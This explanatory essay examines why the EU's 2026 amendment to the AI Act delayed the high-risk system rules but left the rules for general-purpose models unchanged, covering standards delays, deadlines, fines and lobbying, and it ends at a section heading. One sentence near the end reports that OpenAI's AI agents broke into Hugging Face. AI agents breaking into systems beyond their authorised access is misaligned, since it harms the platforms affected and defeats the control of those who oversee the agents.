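# Why the EU delayed its high-risk AI rules but kept its rules for the most capable models

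## The two sets of rules and what the 2026 amendment did to each

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states vote, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year. Its provisions begin to apply in stages. Before the last stages arrived, Parliament and the Council amended the law through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known during its passage as the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The amendment gave the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, at least another year to prepare, but it gave no extra time to the makers of the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

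These two groups of companies answer to different parts of the law. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. As the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the law, the model is only a component, and it becomes part of a system once somebody adds the rest, such as a user interface. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk, and Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models.

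### Systems: what the software is for

The rules for AI systems sort uses into tiers. They ban a few practices outright, such as certain forms of social scoring. They set detailed requirements for high-risk uses, require disclosure when people encounter chatbots or deepfakes, and leave everything else alone. When the Commission drafted the law, it estimated that this last group would include 85% of AI systems.

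An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the law. Annex III covers specific uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists the EU's product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product-safety law also requires an assessment by an outside body.

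Annex III covers software that analyses and filters job applications. This includes, for example, a CV-screening tool that compares applications with the job description and gives the recruiter a list of the five best candidates. The firm selling the tool could still avoid the high-risk rules under an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The marked-up text of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption is open to a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or only does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

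The ranking tool fails this test. The European Commission's *Employment* includes a tool of this kind among its worked examples and treats it as high-risk, even though recruiters remain free to override the ranking. The scores are the main input to the decision, and they could lower the ranking of candidates of one sex or candidates with disabilities. Software that only extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database is exempt. A program that helps applicants improve their own CVs is outside the high-risk category because the employer isn't involved. The law would treat these three programs differently even if they ran on identical technology, because people use them for different things.

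The firm that develops the ranking tool and places it on the market is the "provider", and the employer that uses it is the "deployer". Both have obligations, but the provider's are heavier. The provider must run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. Under this system, it must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, check them against data from the market, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The data for training and testing must also be relevant and representative, which matters for a CV tool because the obvious risk is discrimination. The provider must write technical documentation and design the system so that it records logs automatically and a person can oversee it. The logs must be kept for at least six months, according to the law firm Taylor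 Wessing.

Before the tool goes on sale, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. Within Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, so the CV firm does the assessment itself. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* also requires a quality management system, a signed declaration of conformity, the CE marking found on toys and household appliances, and registration. The scheme resembles European product-safety law and, like that law, depends on technical standards, which were late for AI.

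### Models: what the software can do

A general-purpose model has no single intended use to classify, so the law places some obligations on every provider of such a model and more on providers of the most capable ones.

The base duties mostly concern documentation. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists technical documentation, information for the companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with EU copyright law, a summary of the training content, and cooperation with the authorities. A provider outside the European Economic Area must also appoint a representative inside it. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk.

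The law uses the term "systemic risk" to mark out the top group. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, either because a model reaches many users or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large in a way that can spread at scale. Regulators would find this hard to apply to a particular model, so the law adds a numerical threshold. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities, unless shown otherwise, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations (a one followed by 25 zeros).

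A worked example shows where that line falls. Engineers often estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. A laboratory that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the threshold. The laboratory must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing such a model, even if the model has no customers yet. Training the same model on a quarter as much text would take 6 × 10^24 operations, so the presumption would not apply. The Commission could still designate the model if its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of models above the threshold.

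The laboratory now has four further duties. It must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave badly. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must monitor, report and deal with serious incidents, and it must maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are the same whether customers use the model to write poems or to sort job applications.

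Both sets of rules can apply to a single product. If the CV firm builds its ranking tool on the laboratory's model, the laboratory must follow the rules for models and the firm must follow the high-risk rules. They must also agree in writing on what information and technical access the firm needs from the laboratory. The 2026 amendment gave the firm more time to comply but did not extend the laboratory's deadlines.

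### Who enforces each set, and with what fines

National authorities usually enforce the high-risk rules. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority to check AI systems already on the market. These authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Many governments were slow to set this up, and by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. The Commission alone enforces the model rules across the EU, through its AI Office. The 2026 amendment also gives the AI Office some supervision of AI systems, mainly those whose maker also built the underlying model and those inside very large online platforms.

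The maximum fines for a large company are the same under both sets of rules. A breach of the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act*, a German data-protection consultancy's reproduction of the penalties article. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the same two figures for model providers, and the higher one is the limit. A model provider with a turnover of EUR 10 billion therefore risks a fine of EUR 300 million. Under the high-risk rules, the limit for small firms is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendment extends this concession to companies somewhat above the usual definition of small and medium-sized. Article 101 has no such concession, so a model provider with a turnover of EUR 20 million can be fined up to EUR 15 million, while the limit for a maker of high-risk systems of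 the same size is EUR 600,000.

Besides fines, the Commission's powers over model providers include demanding information, demanding access to a model to evaluate it, requiring measures against a risk, and making a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties.

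### How the amendment became law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package on digital legislation. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. Sources differ on the date of formal adoption. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May, while law firms give 16 June and 29 June.

In a note to the preamble of the official text, the European Parliament and Council date Parliament's position to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. The law firms' two dates are both correct, since each institution had to adopt the text separately, and adoption was complete on 29 June. The May date cannot be right, because Parliament had not yet voted, and it may be a slip for the same day in June. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*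 records the vote as 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining.

The presidents of the two institutions signed the amendment on 8 July. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most new EU laws take effect twenty days after publication. The legislators shortened this to three days, citing urgency, because the high-risk rules for Annex III systems would otherwise have begun to apply on 2 August.

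### What moved and what stayed

Article 113 of the AI Act gives the dates on which its rules start to apply. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the 2024 version, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces the amended version. The separate deadline for older models comes from the European Commission.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment | Change |
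|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules, Annex III systems (sensitive uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk rules, Annex I systems (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Model rules, new models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Model rules, models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | None |
| Commission fines on model providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |

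The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply some time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, but no later than 16 months after the original date for Annex III and 12 months after it for Annex I. Parliament and the Council removed the confirmation step and made those latest dates the new start dates. High-risk providers therefore received the longest delay the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready sooner.

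Each month of delay also lets more systems avoid the high-risk rules, which apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules take effect. Our CV firm can therefore launch its tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. If the tool is intended for public authorities, however, the firm has until August 2030 to comply. Providers of older general-purpose models must comply by August 2027 even if they don't change their models.

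Parliament and the Council also changed the content of the high-risk rules, though most of the changes were minor. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not bring that product into the high-risk category. They allowed more companies to use simplified documentation and shortened the registration form for providers who consider their Annex III system exempt. They told the Commission to identify cases where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can lift the AI Act's duplicate requirement for those cases. The largest change is that the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery; the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For the CV firm, very little changes apart from the date. It still has to manage risks, test its data, document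 the system, provide for human oversight and assess conformity.

The amendment changed only one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models, Article 56(6), which deals with codes of practice. Providers can use these voluntary documents to show that they meet the model rules. The Commission could previously approve a code through a formal legal act, but now it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The legislators thought this sufficient because a code has limited legal effect. Elsewhere in the law, a new Article 4a allows model providers to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias, but it doesn't remove any of their duties. The threshold of 10^25 operations, the four duties for systemic-risk models and the article on fines are unchanged from 2024. The law firm Steptoe likewise advises that the amendment neither suspends nor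 defers the obligations on general-purpose models.

### The puzzle

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for some systems and 12 months for others, and made modest changes to them. They did not postpone or rewrite the model rules, and they let the Commission's power to fine model providers begin on schedule, six days after the amendment entered into force. The maximum fines for large companies are the same under both sets of rules, so the size of the penalties cannot explain the different treatment.

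The model rules may have survived because companies or governments tried to have them delayed or weakened and somebody with enough votes refused. Or nobody may have tried, in which case the question is why those who disliked the rules did not use the chance to change them. The final text would look the same either way, so only the record of the negotiations can show which happened. The answer could differ from one stage to the next, since a demand that lobbyists made in public may never have become an amendment.

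Six explanations compete, and more than one of them could be true:

- The technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, so providers would have had to comply without the specifications on which the scheme relies.
- The model rules already applied when the Commission proposed the delay, and it is easier to move a date that lies ahead than to suspend duties already in force.
- Model providers had a finished code of practice, which most of the leading ones had signed, and so had a practical way to comply.
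- The model rules burden a few firms, most of them American, while the high-risk rules burden a wide range of European industry with influence over its own governments.
- Pressure from the United States against European technology rules made any concession on the model rules look like a surrender of sovereignty.
- The Commission enforces the model rules through its own AI Office, and so had an institutional interest in keeping them.

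## The technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready

When the Commission proposed the delay, it explained that the law states the high-risk requirements in general terms and that the technical documents meant to supply the detail did not exist yet. Without the delay, the first companies would have had to comply in less than nine months.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reported that consultations with businesses and others had found that standards, guidance and compliance tools were missing, and that governments were late in naming the authorities and outside assessors the system needs. The Commission argued that these problems could significantly raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation. The European Parliament and Council repeated much of this reasoning in the preamble to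 the 2026 amendment.

The CV-screening firm's situation supports this argument. The law requires representative data and an accurate tool, but it doesn't specify how many applicants with disabilities the data should include, or how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable. The firm risks a fine if it guesses wrong. If it is cautious, it may pay for tests that no authority would have required, and may have to repeat the work when a standard sets a different method.

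### How a standard comes about and what it is worth

The AI Act follows the product-safety method, in which legislators set the goals and standards bodies write the specifications. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the EU's other digital laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, do not use this method.

The process starts when the Commission sends a formal request listing the legal requirements that the standards must cover. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations made up of national standards bodies, receive the request for AI and can accept or refuse it. In their joint AI committee, JTC 21, experts from companies, universities, consumer groups and other organisations write drafts and try to reach consensus. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. Each draft then goes out for public comment and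 normally to a formal vote of the national bodies.

A published standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission has checked it against the AI Act and, if satisfied, published a reference to it in the Official Journal. After that, if a provider follows the standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this "presumption of conformity" as a shift in the burden of proof. The CV firm would otherwise have to show that its way of testing for bias satisfies the law, but if it follows such a standard, the authority must show that it doesn't. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission described manufacturers that rely on such standards as "automatically deemed compliant".

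Firms could not simply use the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission considers that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new one.

### Two missed deadlines and one finished standard

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, a year before the law was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC had told the Commission that the work was significantly delayed. In April 2025 they said publicly that it would run into 2026, Euronews reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025).

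In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final text of the law. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. The standards bodies had already said that they needed until 2026, and they missed this deadline as well.

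JTC 21 explained the delay to national governments in September 2025, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that reaching consensus took time, and that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. (The slides give the new deadline as August 2026, but the Commission's decision sets it in 2025.) JTC 21 expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had at most a few weeks with the standards before then.

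The standards bodies then took unusual steps to speed up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public comment stage went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and deal with remaining comments in the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. Several people involved opposed this departure from normal practice, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). A year later, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the standards process more transparent, according to its announcement *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

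The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, only one of a high-risk provider's duties. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published the reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that the rest were still in development that month. A list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, shows that the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were all still drafts.

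If the original date had been kept, the high-risk rules would have applied to the CV firm from 2 August 2026, when no standard yet carried a presumption of conformity. The first such standard would have arrived ten weeks later, and it would have covered how to organise quality management but not how to test data. The Commission's warning about the standards was therefore accurate.

### The missing authorities and assessors

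Member states were supposed to have their national regulators in place by August 2025, but most were still missing from the Commission's list the following March. The Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* describes this as the second missed deadline for the guidelines.

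The shortage of assessors had a more technical cause, the lack of a common list of codes for the different kinds of AI. An outside body may assess a high-risk AI system only if a member state has designated that body under the AI Act to assess that kind of AI. Designations therefore require the codes, but the EU adopted the list only with the 2026 amendment. When governments asked in December 2025 whether they could designate bodies before then, the Commission warned that provisional designations could create legal uncertainty and suggested starting with the codes it had just proposed. As a stopgap, the amendment allows assessors already approved under product-safety laws to examine AI systems, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

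The shortage of assessors affects biometric systems and products such as medical devices, but not the CV firm, which carries out its own assessment. The rules for products were not due to apply until August 2027, so the shortage helps justify the 12-month delay for Annex I but does little to justify the 16-month delay for most of Annex III.

However, national governments that were late to appoint authorities could delay the high-risk rules but not the model rules. The Commission enforces the model rules itself, and model providers do not need an outside assessor before they release a model.

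### The trigger that the legislators removed

The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules would apply after it formally confirmed that adequate support was available, six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for Annex I systems. Without that confirmation, the rules would have applied from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the support was available, the CV firm would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, three months before the end date, and a maker of medical devices from 1 March 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to the CV firm, because the six months' notice would have run past the end date.

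The Commission defended this design to national governments in its slides, *AI Omnibus* (2025). It said the fixed dates in the original timetable had not matched the time needed for preparation. A flexible start would avoid the same mistake, while the end dates would give companies some predictability. Governments also questioned the legal form of the decision. The Commission replied that it would only confirm that support was available and would have no mandate to set the start date itself.

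In practice the Commission would have had considerable discretion. Support could mean harmonised standards, "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt itself, or the Commission's own guidelines. The Commission could have judged that its guidelines were enough and started the countdown before the standards were finished.

Denmark, which was chairing the Council's meetings, asked the other governments what they preferred. The options in the Council of the EU's *AI Omnibus* (2025) included the Commission's mechanism, the same mechanism with a stronger role for member states, and a timetable independent of support measures. Parliament and the Council eventually chose this last kind of timetable.

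The preamble to the amendment contains no direct argument against the trigger. The closest passage concerns legal certainty and avoiding further delays, and it calls on the Commission to have support in place in good time. Certainty would matter to the CV firm because, under the trigger, it might have learned its deadline only six months ahead, and the date would have depended on what the Commission considered adequate.

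The trigger also had little benefit. If the standards bodies had met their end-of-2026 target and the Commission had then taken three months to approve the standards, as it did for EN 18286, it could have made its decision around the end of March 2027. The Annex III rules would then have started about two months before their end date, and the Annex I rules about four months before theirs.

The fixed dates weaken the Commission's explanation, though, because the high-risk rules will now apply on 2 December 2027 whether or not the remaining standards are finished. The Commission's own end dates also allowed the rules to start without them. If it is unfair to apply the rules without standards, it will be just as unfair in December 2027. Both the Commission and the legislators evidently saw the missing standards as a reason to allow more time, but not as a reason to wait until they were finished.

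### Whether companies could have complied anyway

The Commission made this point itself in the December slides, when it answered a question about what would happen if the standards were still missing in December 2027. It said that it was preparing guidelines for use until the standards are ready, and that standards are voluntary and providers can comply without them. That is legally correct, and it means that the CV firm could have complied in August 2026. The claim that companies can't be held to the rules without standards is therefore too strong.

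Providers could have complied in August 2026 without the standards, but doing so would have been expensive and uncertain. Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that a provider can use other specifications but must then show in its own documentation how they connect to the legal requirements. This gives the provider more flexibility but also a heavier burden of proof. The guidelines that were supposed to bridge the gap were still unfinished when the Commission gave its answer.

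The legislators relied on this weaker claim. According to the preamble, the delays threatened to make the rules less effective and to raise costs by more than keeping the original date could justify. The Commission published little that would let an outsider check this judgement about costs and benefits. It carried out no formal impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real policy options to compare. It estimated savings of EUR 297 million to EUR 433 million, but for the whole proposal rather than the delay alone.

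The timing of the proposal raises another doubt. The Commission had known about the late standards since September 2024. In April 2025 its spokesperson said only that it might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were not ready (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). It proposed a postponement in November 2025, after companies had campaigned for months to "stop the clock". By then the standards bodies' target had also slipped to the end of 2026, well after the rules were due to start. Because the problem had become worse, the change of course does not prove that the Commission was looking for an excuse. But the late standards alone do not explain why it preferred a delay to other available remedies, such as common specifications and faster guidelines.

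Some critics think the AI Act's requirements are a bigger problem than the unfinished standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and demands too much of their providers. On this view, the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy time. If Raposo is right, finished standards will show the CV firm how to comply, but the requirements will still be too heavy.

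The Commission, by contrast, stated in its proposal that the amendments did not affect the substantive requirements for high-risk systems. This is consistent with its explanation, because late preparation calls for more time, not different rules. The exception for machinery, which Parliament and the Council added, fits that explanation less well. They justified it by overlaps with the EU's machinery law, and those overlaps would have existed even if every standard had been ready.

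### The model rules had no standards either

Missing standards do not easily explain why the EU kept the model rules. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can also benefit from a presumption of conformity if they follow a harmonised standard. But no such standard exists. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. The high-risk standards were late, but the CV firm could read drafts of some of them, while a laboratory training a large model had none to read. If missing standards justified a delay, model providers had a stronger case for one.

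Model providers had the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, shortly before the model rules began to apply. The Commission describes codes and standards as similar practical tools. Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the code "quasi-mandatory" in practice, because companies that sign it get a clearer way to show compliance and those that refuse may face closer scrutiny. When the model rules took effect, a laboratory had a document that described how to carry out its duties, while the CV firm would have had nothing comparable for most of its duties.

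The code is a weaker legal substitute for a harmonised standard. The legislators wrote in the preamble to the 2026 amendment that such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity. A provider may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but this does not shift the burden of proof as a harmonised standard would. If the Commission doubts that a laboratory's safety testing is good enough, the laboratory can point to the code, but it cannot require the Commission to presume that the testing complies.

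The legislators let the model rules continue without a presumption of conformity, so they did not treat one as essential. The Commission's explanation works better if it concerns practical guidance of any kind, because model providers had some and high-risk providers had very little. But it then depends on the code as much as on the missing standards. On this reading, the Commission is also partly responsible for the difference, because it had to write the high-risk guidelines that could have played a similar role, and it was late with them.

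## The model rules already applied when the delay was proposed

When the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, the model rules had applied for three and a half months, and the first high-risk rules were more than eight months away. The Commission noted this difference in the proposal, which calls the model obligations "already applicable". One explanation based on this timing is that legislators left the model rules alone because it was too late to postpone their start.

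Legislators can postpone a rule that has not started just by changing one date in Article 113 to a later one. In November 2025 the CV-screening firm had no duties under the high-risk rules, and a later date meant it would have none for a while longer.

Stopping the model rules would have been messier. For example, a laboratory that released a new model in September 2025 would have had to follow them from the start. If the 2026 amendment had suspended the rules until December 2027, the laboratory would have had to comply for about ten months, stopped having to for sixteen, and then had to comply again. If the CV firm had built its tool on that model, it would have lost its right to information about the model during those sixteen months.

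A suspension would also have been unfair to companies that had already paid to comply. Three weeks before the model rules began, Caroli and Uuk (2025) similarly warned in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* that a delay would penalise companies that had prepared in good faith. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that took part in the drafting process for the code of practice.) The argument also counts against postponing the high-risk rules, since some providers had prepared for those too, but it is stronger once a duty is binding.

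### Governments raise the idea of a pause

In the two months before the model rules started on 2 August 2025, governments and companies were still arguing about whether to stop them from taking effect.

Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, put the question of a delay on the agenda. According to DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application*, the Polish-led plan reportedly included a pause until the technical standards were available. Digital ministers discussed the idea in Luxembourg on 6 June. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* that Czechia proposed a two-year delay, Germany was open to an extension, and Spain warned that simplification must not turn into deregulation.

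Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, told the ministers that the EU should keep open the option of delaying "some parts" of the law in case the standards and guidelines came too late. In the remark as quoted in CADE's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays* (2025), she did not specify which parts. She also warned that even discussing a delay makes companies less willing to apply the rules, according to heise's *AI Regulation*.

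Five days later Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, said in an interview that pausing the model rules should also be an option if the code of practice was late (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*). The code had been due in early May, and the Commission now expected to publish it in early July. Standerski opposed an unconditional pause and wanted each set of rules to wait for its own compliance tools, which were technical standards for high-risk systems and the code for models.

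Standerski acknowledged that the timetable did not work, because the model rules would take effect in August and the Commission planned to propose legislation only in the last quarter of the year. As a stopgap, he suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not take governments to the European Court of Justice for failing to implement the law. This would have protected governments more than model providers, because the providers' duties come directly from the AI Act and only the Commission can fine them.

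### The chief executives' letter and the Commission's refusal

On 3 July 2025, a group of European chief executives wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Virkkunen and two other commissioners to ask for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the model rules. The letter's subject line was "Stop the Clock". The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, a French developer of AI models, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025).

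News reports put the number of signatories at "more than 40" to 50. The list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* has 50 names, but four of them are associations or initiatives rather than companies, which probably explains why some reports count 46 chief executives.

The executives wanted time for companies to prepare and for the EU to simplify the rules. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) quotes their specific complaint about the model rules, which was that the rules would start in August even though the code was still unpublished. The Commission published the code a week after the letter, which made that complaint much weaker.

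The Commission refused the next day. At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period." He explained that Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into the law and the Commission had to enforce them. He named both the August 2025 deadline for models and the August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems, and treated them alike.

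This reason cannot explain why the two sets of rules were later treated differently, because it applied equally to both. Four and a half months after the briefing, the Commission proposed to change one of the two deadlines. It had not ruled this out. Regnier had mentioned the simplification package planned for later in the year, and another spokesperson had said that all options for the package remained open, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

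Regnier also said the Commission was willing to discuss when signatories would start applying the code, possibly as late as the end of 2025. Caroli and Uuk took this to mean that the AI Office would give signatories time to adapt and would talk to non-signatories before investigating them. The model rules started on schedule, but providers could not be fined until a year later.

### The Commission had already left the models out

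On 11 June, more than seven weeks before the model rules took effect, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission's internal discussions about a delay had so far concerned only the high-risk rules. If that is right, the Commission was already treating the two sets of rules differently before either applied, so the start of the model rules in August cannot have caused that choice.

The report relies on unnamed sources and covers the discussions only up to that point, but later coverage is consistent with it. Four days after the model rules took effect, *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described the pending decision as being about the high-risk requirements. The Commission was still undecided about those requirements when MLex published *EU keeps buying time on AI Act's potential pause*, and there was no sign that it was also considering a delay to the model rules.

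A defender of the calendar explanation can plausibly reply that officials were looking ahead. If the Commission did not plan to propose anything before the last quarter of 2025, its officials had little reason to discuss postponing rules that would start in August. Standerski described the same difficulty.

But the Commission had set that schedule itself. It could have proposed a short law that only changed dates, as the EU had already done for companies' sustainability duties. It is uncertain whether Parliament and the Council could have adopted such a law before August. The 2026 amendment took eight months from proposal to publication, although it covered much more than dates. By June, the August deadline made it difficult to pause the model rules, and the Commission showed no interest in trying.

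### Two dates for models that still lay ahead

A larger problem with the calendar explanation is that two dates for models were still in the future in November 2025, and they were the same dates on which the high-risk rules were due to start. On 2 August 2026, the original date for Annex III systems, the Commission would gain its powers to enforce the model rules and impose fines. On 2 August 2027, the original date for Annex I systems, providers of models on the market before August 2025 would have to comply. The legislators postponed both dates for high-risk systems but kept the dates for models.

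The EU could have postponed the Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers simply by adding a line to Article 113. That article, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, sets a special early date for model providers' duties but expressly excludes the article on fines from it. It sets no early date for the Commission's investigative powers either, so those powers follow the law's general date of 2 August 2026, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*.

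During the first year, providers had to comply, but the Commission expected them to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff, according to the timeline in SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of Commission guidance. If legislators had delayed the Commission's enforcement powers to December 2027, along with the Annex III rules, the laboratory would have kept all its duties, but the Commission could not have fined it for another sixteen months. Model providers would have gained much of the benefit of a pause without legislators having to suspend duties already in force.

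The deadline for older models would have been just as easy to postpone, because the duties did not yet bind those models in November 2025. The two extra years for these models were meant to give companies time to adapt, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

The legislators amended the article that contains this deadline. The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows that they rewrote the paragraph on high-risk systems already on the market and added one giving older generative AI systems until December 2026 to label their output in machine-readable form. They did not change the paragraph between these two, which covers older models.

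The Commission did not propose to move either date. Its proposed changes to Article 113 set new dates only for the high-risk rules and for a group of articles that amend other EU laws. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned lobbying paper from the 2026 negotiations, calls for a pause of the whole framework, explicitly including the model rules. The paper, which is in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes a single starting date in August 2028 at the earliest.

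The paper does not mention the Commission's fines separately, but pausing the duties would have left nothing to fine. The final text did not include the pause. Still, the paper asked legislators in 2026 to pause rules that had already applied for months, so the idea was at least conceivable.

### Enforcement starts on schedule

The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, two days after it announced that it would start enforcing the model rules (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

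The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the Commission had wanted a practical reason to postpone its own powers, it could have cited this small staff, as it had cited the missing national authorities when it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The Commission's problem was smaller, though, because the AI Office existed while many governments had yet to name an authority.

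Enforcement began days after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident made the new powers look timely, but it cannot be why legislators kept the date, because Parliament and the Council had finished adopting the amendment in June.

### How far the calendar explains the difference

The date of the proposal is a good explanation for why the legislators did not give new models a later start. By November 2025, a later start would have suspended duties that companies were already carrying out. The date may also have made the Commission reluctant to postpone the fines. Providers had known since 2024 that they would have one year of duties without penalties, and extending that year would have partly suspended rules already in force.

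That second argument is weaker, because the legislators did change other rules that already applied. Since February 2025, the AI Act had required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council softened this duty. Companies must now take measures to support such knowledge but need not guarantee any specific level. The legislators argued that the stricter duty did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones. They could likewise have rewritten the model rules without changing any date, for example by removing one of the four duties for systemic-risk models.

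The timing also does little to explain why the deadline for older models was kept, since it was as far away as the one for AI in regulated products. In 2026 the legislators were free to change that deadline, the fines and the content of the duties, but the Commission had not proposed changing any of them.

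## The code of practice for models was finished and signed

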